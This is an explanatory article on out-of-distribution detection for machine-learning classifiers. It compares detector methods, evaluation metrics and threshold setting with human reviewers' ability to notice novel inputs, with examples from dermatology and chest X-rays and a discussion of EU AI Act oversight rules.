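# Automated out-of-distribution detectors compared with human recognition of novel inputs

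## Kinds of novel input and how noticing them is measured

A machine-learning model learns from a finite set of examples and eventually receives an input of a kind they did not include. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program meant to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the model's answer. Organisations that use automated decisions often expect a human reviewer to notice unusual cases. The reviewer checks the system's inputs or decisions and can override them.

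In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers trained on eight diagnoses. The test images also included scars, eczema and psoriasis, which were not among the eight. The classifiers could assign these images to a ninth, "not trained" category, but they seldom did so correctly. They most often labelled them as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, probably because basal cell carcinomas are pink, as were most of the untaught lesions.

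Yet the same classifiers did better than dermatologists on most of the diagnoses in their training data. When a system outperforms its reviewer on routine cases, the reviewer adds little by rechecking them, and the remaining job is often to spot cases the system should not have answered. However, a later study of 652 physicians and 1,117 cases, described in EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts*, found that AI systems could outperform less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists. Leaving routine cases to the system is therefore most tempting when the reviewer is a junior doctor or a generalist, who may also know fewer of the diseases missing from the training data.

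### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under point 4(a), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must reach its users in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The overseers must also be able to disregard or override its output.

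Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it doesn't define an anomaly, mention unfamiliar inputs or set a rate at which overseers must succeed. If a model confidently diagnoses basal cell carcinoma from a picture of a scar, it appears to be operating normally until someone looks at the picture. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works, and only the experiments could show whether reviewers catch novel inputs.

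Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the sectoral laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. A high-risk skin classifier sold as a medical device would fall under the 2028 date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

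### Five kinds of novelty

The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, that a model learned from. An OOD, or novel, input comes from a different source or is of a different kind than the training data. Far novelty is plainly unlike the training data, as when someone sends a street photo to a chest X-ray model or, in an example from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Near novelty closely resembles the training data without belonging to it. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Roy, Ren and colleagues studied skin diseases that were absent from a classifier's training data but can look much like the ones in it.

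Researchers also sort novel inputs by what has changed. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model was never taught. For one test in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a chest X-ray classifier on ten findings and held back four others, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In covariate shift, the class is known but the image or record looks different because of noise, a new scanner or a pen mark. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) used skin photographs containing ink marks and colour charts, which change the image but not the correct class.

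Yang and colleagues describe the difference using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the training data, where X is the input and Y is its correct label. Changed conditions alter P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y), the distribution of labels. A new category alters both, because pictures of a new disease are also new inputs. Since P(X) changes in either case, most methods built to detect one kind of change also react to the other. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a flag alone whether the disease is unknown or somebody has drawn on the skin.

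New categories and changed conditions call for different responses. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a classifier cannot correctly label an input from a new category, so it should hand the case over. Under changed conditions its label may still be right, and researchers more often test whether a model classifies such inputs correctly than whether it rejects them. If a detector flags a correctly diagnosed mole because there is ink beside it, the flag may be a success or a nuisance, depending on what the detector is for.

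The fifth kind is contextual oddity, in which every part of the input is familiar but the combination, place or order is wrong. Examples include a chest X-ray with the heart on the right side of the body and a hospital record in which the discharge comes before the admission. Yang and colleagues mention contextual anomalies as a separate type, common in data recorded over time, but leave them out of their survey.

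These kinds overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed conditions as two independent axes, so that one input can be novel on both, and either sort of change can be slight or gross. For a model trained on frontal chest X-rays, the combinations look like this:

| | New category | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Near | A frontal chest X-ray showing a disease the model never learned | A frontal chest X-ray of a known disease from a slightly different scanner |
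| Far | A street photo | A chest X-ray of a known disease, blurred until the ribs hardly show |

There is no agreed boundary between near and far novelty. Roy and colleagues count poor-quality photographs as far. *DIAGNOSE* (2022), which ranks medical scenarios by difficulty, places badly captured images one step harder than unrelated ones, because they may share content with the training images. Anthony and colleagues note that "near" typically means hard to detect, and that a fixed boundary would presuppose a perfect detector. This usage risks circularity, because if near novelty is defined as whatever detectors do badly on, their poor results on it follow from the definition. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting images by why they are novel, whether they are unrelated to the task, were prepared incorrectly, or show a disease missing from the training data.

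The vocabulary fits people even less well. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that a person has no finite, controlled training set, so it is unclear what would be out-of-distribution for a person. They propose measuring distance by how difficult people find the images instead. For each type and level of image distortion, they convert people's accuracy at naming the object to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of being right. They then subtract the average logit for undistorted images and divide by the standard deviation for undistorted images. They class moderate drops as near, larger drops as far, and conditions where people do no better than chance as "extreme".

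That scale suits a study of recognition errors, but it does not measure whether people notice that an input is unusual. A badly blurred photograph is hard to name but easy to see as odd. For comparing detectors with reviewers, novelty is better defined for both relative to the model's training data, even though an input can then be novel for the model and familiar to the reviewer. For example, a dermatologist may name a scar at once but raise no concern about the system if nobody has explained that the classifier was never trained on scars.

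Rare inputs differ from novel ones because a model may already have trained on examples of them. Once it has trained on a few cases of a rare disease, that disease lies inside the training distribution, in a sparse part of it. In the skin collection Roy and colleagues used, 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases and hundreds of others shared the rest, some with a single case each. Li and colleagues likewise note that outliers may come from sparse regions of the training data without any distribution shift. To separate rarity from novelty, Roy and colleagues put different rare conditions in the training and test sets, so that every rare condition in the test set was also unseen. The distinction also matters in research on people. The low-prevalence effect, the rise in missed targets when targets are rare, concerns known targets. An airport screener looking for knives, for example,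 knows what a knife looks like, however seldom one turns up.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a detector scores nine inputs on a scale from 0 to 100. The five familiar inputs score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and the four novel ones score 35, 60, 80 and 90. A threshold of 50 catches three of the four novel inputs and wrongly flags one of the five familiar ones. Lowering the threshold to 35 catches all four novel inputs but wrongly flags two familiar ones.

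AUROC sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The nine inputs form 20 pairs of one novel and one familiar input, and the novel one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85%. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

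The false alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged at the single threshold where the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. With only four novel inputs, that means catching all four, so the FPR95 here is two in five, or 40%. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 85%, yet a user who wants to miss almost no novel inputs must accept false alarms on 40% of familiar ones.

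Published figures need to be read with care because some evaluations, as Yang and colleagues describe, treat normal inputs rather than novel ones as the "positive" class. Switching the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the scores are reversed too, but FPR95 becomes the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted. For the nine scores above, it would be 50% instead of 40%.

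Psychologists describe human observers with a related pair of measures. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell novel cases from familiar ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a case as novel. The usual index of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of novel cases reported, F is the share of familiar cases wrongly reported, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who reports 84% of novel cases and 16% of familiar ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A colleague with the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion might report 50% of novel cases and 2.3% of familiar ones, for a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2.

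Judging the two reviewers by detection rate alone would make the cautious one look much worse. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing a person with a detector, because a study of reviewers often yields one detection rate and one false alarm rate, while a detector can run at any threshold. Their detection rates can be compared fairly once the detector's threshold is set to match the person's false alarm rate. Under the standard assumption that scores for familiar and novel inputs follow normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 92%.

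### When novel inputs are scarce

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common novel inputs are. This makes them convenient for comparing detectors, but they don't measure how likely a flag is to be correct. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are novel, a detector that catches 95% of novel inputs with a 5% false alarm rate will flag 9 or 10 novel inputs and about 500 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand.

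Test sets rarely contain so few novel images. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images in the 2019 skin challenge, which Combalia and colleagues analysed, belonged to the unknown category, or about a quarter. On that mixture, about 86% of the same imaginary detector's flags would be correct. Cao and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and novel images, which would raise the figure to 95%. A detector that looks dependable on such a test can still produce mostly false alarms in a clinic where one image in a thousand is novel.

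By the same arithmetic, the cautious reviewer, with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2.3%, would find 5 of the 10 novel inputs and raise about 230 false alarms, so again only about 2% of the reports would be right. If the reviewer became more cautious, with the same sensitivity but a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about one report in eight would be right, but the reviewer would find only one or two of the 10 novel inputs.

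## How automated detectors score an input

Most detectors compute their novelty score from a classifier already trained for another task. Of the 40 detectors that Anthony and colleagues compared, 30 do this without changing the classifier. Five change how the classifier learns, and five use a separate model.

A skin classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and its layers turn that grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a network with 512 of them. Single features rarely have an obvious meaning, but images of the same class usually end up with similar lists. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, or raw class scores, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. A detector reduces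 the features, the logits or both to one novelty score:

input x → features h → logits ℓ → novelty score S(x) → flag if S(x) ≥ threshold

Many papers reverse the sign and score familiarity instead. In the formulas below, a higher S(x) always means a more novel input.

### Scores from the logits

Classifiers usually convert their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

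pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities to detect novel inputs. As a novelty score, their maximum softmax probability becomes

S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

Intuitively, the probability should be more spread out across the classes when an image fits none of them well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and researchers still compare new detectors against Hendrycks and Gimpel's score.

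The size of the top probability is a poor guide to whether an input is novel, but a detector can still use it if familiar inputs usually score higher than novel ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier's top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually received even higher probabilities.

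Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (8, 1, 0) and another image (3, −4, −5). The second image's logits are each 5 lower, which divides every exponential by about 148. That factor cancels when softmax divides by the total, so both images get a top probability of 99.9%, although the second image's logits reflect much less evidence for every class.

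The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed it from physics-inspired models that assign low energy to data they have learned. In its simplest form it is

S(x) = E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

For (8, 1, 0) the exponentials add up to about 2,985, whose natural logarithm is 8.0, so the energy is −8.0. For (3, −4, −5) they add up to about 20.1 and the energy is −3.0. The second image has the higher energy, so it counts as more novel. Papers often report negative energy, which is higher for familiar inputs. Here it would be 8.0 for the first image and 3.0 for the second.

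Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a real pair of images. Their classifier had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. They also derived the link between the two scores:

ln(maxᵢ pᵢ) = maxᵢ ℓᵢ + E(x)

Familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy than novel ones, so adding the two values cancels much of the difference between the groups.

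Familiar images tend to have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct class, which then dominates the sum. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the usual loss depends only on the differences between logits. A training image with logits (3, −4, −5) has the same loss as one with (8, 1, 0). Researchers do observe an energy gap in trained networks, but its size can vary from one network to another. *TriScore* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that some classes tend to receive larger logits than others regardless of the image. It subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

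### Distances between features

Other detectors go back a step to the features and measure how far an input lies from the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. They compute the mean μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix C for all classes together, which records how much the features vary within a class and which of them vary together. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

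S(x) = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

If the features vary independently, this is the same as dividing each feature's difference from the class mean by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs already vary a lot. Suppose a single class is centred on (0, 0) and its two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) lies 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, so its score is 1.5² = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far away in ordinary distance but lies 3 standard deviations out, so its score is 3² = 9, four times as high. This weighting makes sense if the variation comes from lighting or camera angle, but a novel input can also differ from familiar ones in a direction where they vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues use this to explain why the score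 misses black ink on skin photographs more often than red ink.

All classes share one covariance matrix because there are rarely enough examples to estimate a separate one for each class, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. With 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, but a class may have only a few hundred images.

Real features need not form bell-shaped clouds. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of a trained network and found that they did not follow normal distributions. Their own score drops the assumption and looks up the closest training examples. It first divides each list of features by its length, so that only its direction matters, and then measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

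S(x) = ‖ĥ(x) − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖

Here ĥ(x) stands for the rescaled features of the input and ĥ₍ₖ₎ for those of its k-th nearest neighbour. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A larger k requires a group of similar training images for an input to look familiar, whereas with k = 1 a single odd image nearby would be enough. The rescaling also matters, since they found that nearest-neighbour distances in an ordinary classifier's features worked poorly without it.

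On the same classifier, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, nearest-neighbour distance also accepted 29% of novel images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour detector has to store features for every training image, but searching them takes milliseconds with modern software.

### Models of the data itself

A classifier learns whatever separates its classes, while a generative model learns to imitate the data as a whole. Some generative models can also compute a probability density p(x) for any input, which suggests the most direct score of all:

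S(x) = −log p(x)

The idea goes back at least to 1994. It needs no class labels, and it seems at first to measure what a detector should, which is how unusual an input is under the training distribution.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with flow models, which convert an image x reversibly into a code u that follows a simple known distribution. The density of the image is then

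log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around the image. They trained a flow model on CIFAR-10 and expressed its likelihoods in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely than photographs of the kind it had trained on. Two other types of generative model showed the same reversal. A flow model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely. The reversal therefore depends on the particular pair of datasets, and a developer who tested only the second pair would have missed it.

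Reconstruction error avoids computing a density. An autoencoder compresses each input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it has practised only on familiar data, it should rebuild unfamiliar data badly. With f as the compressing step and g as the rebuilding step, the score is

S(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The length of the code needs careful tuning. If it is too long, the autoencoder can copy almost anything, and if it is too short, even familiar inputs come out blurred. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) replaced this fixed bottleneck with noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so the detector can add noise to the input, let the model clean it up and compare the result with the original. More noise leaves less of the input to copy, and the detector can try many noise levels without retraining the model. Javid,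 Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, write the score as an average over noise levels t and random noise ε:

S(x) = average of ‖D(αₜx + βₜε, t) − x‖²

D is the trained denoiser, and αₜ and βₜ set the mixture of image and noise. This score depends partly on how easy an image is to denoise, so a simple novel image can score as more familiar than a complicated familiar one. Javid and colleagues therefore add a second measurement. They nudge the noisy image slightly in many directions and record how strongly the denoiser's internal features respond. They then put both measurements on a common scale and take a weighted average. Their detector's average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the next-best detector they tested.

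### Disagreement among several networks

A developer can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and see whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced such ensembles as a simple way of estimating uncertainty. For classifiers, Li and colleagues set out the standard way of splitting that uncertainty into two parts:

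entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose four networks classify two photographs, each of which could show a mole or a melanoma. For the first photograph, every network gives each diagnosis 50%. For the second, two networks give 100% to a mole and two give 100% to a melanoma. The average prediction is 50–50 for both photographs, with an entropy of one bit. Disagreement between the networks is zero for the first photograph, which may be a hard case of a familiar kind. For the second, disagreement accounts for the whole bit. That is better evidence of novelty, because networks trained on the same examples should make similar predictions wherever those examples were plentiful.

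When the networks predict quantities rather than classes, disagreement is the variance of their predictions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use this version to monitor software agents that learn by trial and error:

S(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŷₘ − ȳ‖²

M is the number of networks, ŷₘ is the prediction of network m, and ȳ is the average prediction. The result is not the probability that something is wrong. Li and colleagues argue that networks trained on very large amounts of familiar data can also agree on novel inputs.

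### Training on sample outliers

All the scores so far can work without a single novel example. Outlier exposure gives that up. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on their usual images and on a large, varied collection of unrelated ones, with the objective

loss = ordinary loss on training images + λ × H(U; f(x′))

Here x′ is an outlier, f(x′) is the classifier's set of probabilities for it, and U gives every class the same probability. The cross-entropy H is smallest when f(x′) matches U, so a classifier with ten classes learns to give each class a probability of about 10% for an outlier. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. After this training, the detector can use the ordinary softmax score, which differs more between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images than it did before.

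Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with a sample of outliers cut its average false alarm rate at 95% detection from 34.9% to 9.5%. Such training also helped somewhat with novel inputs unlike the sample outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. Outliers made by adding noise to images did not improve detection of other novel images, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern.

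Liu and colleagues adapted the method to the energy score. Their extra loss penalises familiar images whose energy rises above one limit and outliers whose energy falls below another:

extra loss = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers, so the choice of outliers matters a great deal. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), random natural photographs were of little use as outliers for finding defects in manufactured goods, where the anomalies are subtle.

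Li and colleagues showed that a simpler variant, which adds an explicit "other" class, can learn to recognise only some kinds of new input. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the trained classes. In a separate test, outlier exposure improved detection of most new categories but lowered the classifier's accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%. For a clinic about to replace its camera, that loss could outweigh the better detection.

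Researchers have recently looked for better outliers. *FodFoM* (2024) uses large general-purpose models to generate fake outliers, so the developer doesn't have to collect them. This makes a varied sample easier to get, but someone still has to decide what the fakes should look like.

### Setting the threshold

Developers normally set the threshold using only familiar inputs. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 familiar images that were not used in training. The developer scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and places the threshold just above the 950th, so that the detector flags the remaining 50, or 5%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the general method for nearest-neighbour distances, which is to sort the n distances and take the one at position n × (1 − α), where α is the tolerable false alarm rate.

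*Beyond Penalization* (2026) sets its threshold at a percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training data. This is convenient, but a model usually reconstructs its training examples better than new ones, so the threshold may be too low and produce more false alarms than planned. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for one of their detectors at the highest score among familiar examples held back from training, which keeps false alarms rare but misses more novel inputs.

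Setting the threshold this way controls the false alarm rate, provided that future familiar inputs resemble the ones used to set it. However, a developer who has seen only familiar inputs cannot predict the detection rate. In tests by Sun and colleagues, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier missed 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places.

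Developers can't set the threshold in advance to catch a chosen share of novel inputs, such as 95%. They would need a sample of the novel inputs the detector will receive, with each kind in the right proportion, and if they had one, they could add it to the training data. A hospital therefore can't find the threshold used for FPR95 before deployment, although researchers can find it in a test.

A stand-in sample of novel inputs helps only to the extent that it resembles the novel inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues selected the feature directions that best separated one set of novel images from the training data. Mahalanobis distance then detected that set better but did worse on images of textures and wildlife. The same problem affects every other detector setting, such as the number of neighbours or the layer that supplies the features. Lee and colleagues criticised an earlier detector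 because its settings were tuned on novel samples, which they called "often impossible" in practice, and reported that their own detector could work without such samples.

Javid and colleagues create substitutes for novel inputs by rotating familiar images or turning them upside down. They then choose the layer whose response best separates the altered copies from the originals. This requires no real novel inputs, but it depends on the assumption that a layer sensitive to rotation will also be sensitive to the novel inputs that appear later.

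### Which detectors are competitive now

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the widest recent comparison for image classifiers, tests 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, trained on the same photographs by different methods. SCALE, which reshapes the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, a 2020 detector that compares statistics from many layers of the network, came second with 6.54. Maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked methods.

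The top detector's average rank was about 5, so other detectors often beat it. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE and similar detectors did best on the standard version of the network, on which their designers had probably developed them. For classifiers trained with newer techniques, Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour distance, GRAM or a relative of Mahalanobis distance, because changes in training method affect these less. Their comparison may overstate the performance of detectors with adjustable settings, because the team tuned those settings on a sample that included novel images.

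Li and colleagues rate the softmax score more favorably, describing it as still highly competitive. Both assessments may be right for the models they are based on, because so much depends on the classifier. The score requires no extra computation, so a more elaborate detector should at least beat it on the same classifier.

Of the remaining families, plain likelihood is now mainly a cautionary example, while researchers including Javid and colleagues are actively studying reconstruction with diffusion models. Mahalanobis distance, autoencoders and ensembles are also still used outside image classification, and Mittag and colleagues include all three among the eight standard detectors in their benchmark.

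Large pretrained models mostly change where the features come from. A developer can apply the same formulas to features from a network trained on a vast collection of images. Li and colleagues tested models up to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale image data. Bigger models and more varied training data generally improved detection, but only slowly when the novel images closely resembled the familiar ones. To estimate an upper limit, they trained a simple classifier on labelled features from both familiar and novel images, which no real detector would have. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95%, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse.

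Other detectors use models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and can score an image by how well it fits the names of the known classes. Anthony and colleagues left these detectors out of their comparison because the models had probably been trained on the public test images or similar ones. Such broad training could be useful in a clinic, where a model that has learned from pictures of scars may help to separate them from the diagnoses a skin classifier knows. But it makes test results harder to interpret, because a good result could reflect a general ability to detect novelty or earlier training on the same pictures.

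## Why networks can be confident about inputs unlike their training data

Detectors that use a classifier's logits rely on its confidence, meaning its top probability, tending to drop on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it only requires the classifier to separate the training classes from one another. The boundaries between those classes divide up all possible inputs, including ones that resemble none of the classes. An input can therefore be far from every training example and also far from any boundary, so the classifier can assign it to one class with high confidence.

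### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images unlike the training data that networks would still classify with high confidence. They altered images at random and, for each class, kept the image with the highest confidence so far. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced images that looked like static but that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

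A classifier trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only about 22%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99%. Images built from regular shapes worked better, with a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of them contained a detail typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. The classifier can confidently label an image as a baseball based on a detail that separates baseballs from the other 999 classes, even if the rest of the baseball is missing.

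Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. For the ImageNet classifier, the median confidence of newly made fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. The digit classifier was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining. When they averaged three networks of different designs, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. All these images came from a deliberate search against networks that are now more than a decade old. The results show that networks can confidently label meaningless images, but not how often a camera would produce such images.

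### Why confidence rises with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, almost every direction in input space contains inputs far from the training data that the network classifies with high confidence. These networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

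For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the logit of each class k is

ℓₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ

The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, so a straight line that leaves the region never re-enters it. There are finitely many such regions.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight ray. Because the ray can't return to a region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them. From there on,

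ℓₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

Let m be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its probability is

pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₘ exp(−[α(vₘ − vⱼ)·x + aₘ − aⱼ]))

The expression in square brackets is the lead of class m over class j. It grows in proportion to α, so every exponential shrinks towards zero and pₘ tends to 1. For example, with two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the top probability is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in the same region, so that exact ties can occur only in a vanishingly small share of directions. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this requirement.

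Some of the scores described earlier fail for the same reason. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases how far away an input must be to reach the same probability. If the largest logit rises along the ray, the energy falls without limit and the input is scored as more and more familiar. Mahalanobis distance avoids this particular problem because the features also grow in proportion to α, so their squared distance from every class mean grows roughly with α². The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues discards this growth in length when it divides the features by their length.

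The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and the ray soon leaves the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by a growing α until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

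Unscaled novel images usually cause less extreme overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence averaged 95% on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise. The AUROC for house numbers was still 85%. The theorem is more directly relevant to hospital records, whose values may have no upper limit. A laboratory result entered in the wrong unit could move a record far in one direction and make the prediction more confident.

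### Remedies and what they guarantee

Hein and colleagues also proved that an older type of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network, does not have this problem. Its logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples xᵢ:

ℓₖ(x) = Σᵢ wₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero. All the logits then approach zero too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. The probabilities are guaranteed to lie within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

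r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With 10 classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any distance above about 2.2. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar result for a family of neural networks as a very important open problem.

For ordinary networks, they proposed a training method that lacks this guarantee. Half the images in each training batch are noise, and the network learns to give every class the same probability for them. This resembles outlier exposure with artificial outliers. In the stronger version, ACET, the training program searches near each noise image for one that the network classifies more confidently, and trains on that instead.

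ACET reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on noise from 83% to 10% and raised the AUROC for house numbers from 85% to 98%. For CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other categories, the AUROC stayed at about 85%. The theorem still applies to the retrained network, which reached 99.9% confidence on noise images when they were multiplied by a median of 45, compared with 8 before retraining.

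In a more recent proposal, Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), the network assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. It can therefore assign some belief to "mole or melanoma" without dividing it between the two. Manchingal reports better detection than with traditional approaches, but a set of known diagnoses still doesn't include a disease that was missing from the training data.

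### Why likelihood can mislead

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool because it could also estimate how probable the image is. A confident label would then carry less weight if the image was improbable. However, Nalisnick and colleagues later found that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, which is a strong reason not to rely on such estimates.

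An example with normal curves produces the same reversal. Suppose each pixel value in familiar images varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and a model has learned this exactly. In novel images, the standard deviation is only 1. The novel values lie closer to the peak of the model's curve, so their log density is higher by 0.375 on average. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If they varied independently, the difference would add up to more than 1,100, and the model would assign a higher likelihood to practically every novel image than to any familiar one.

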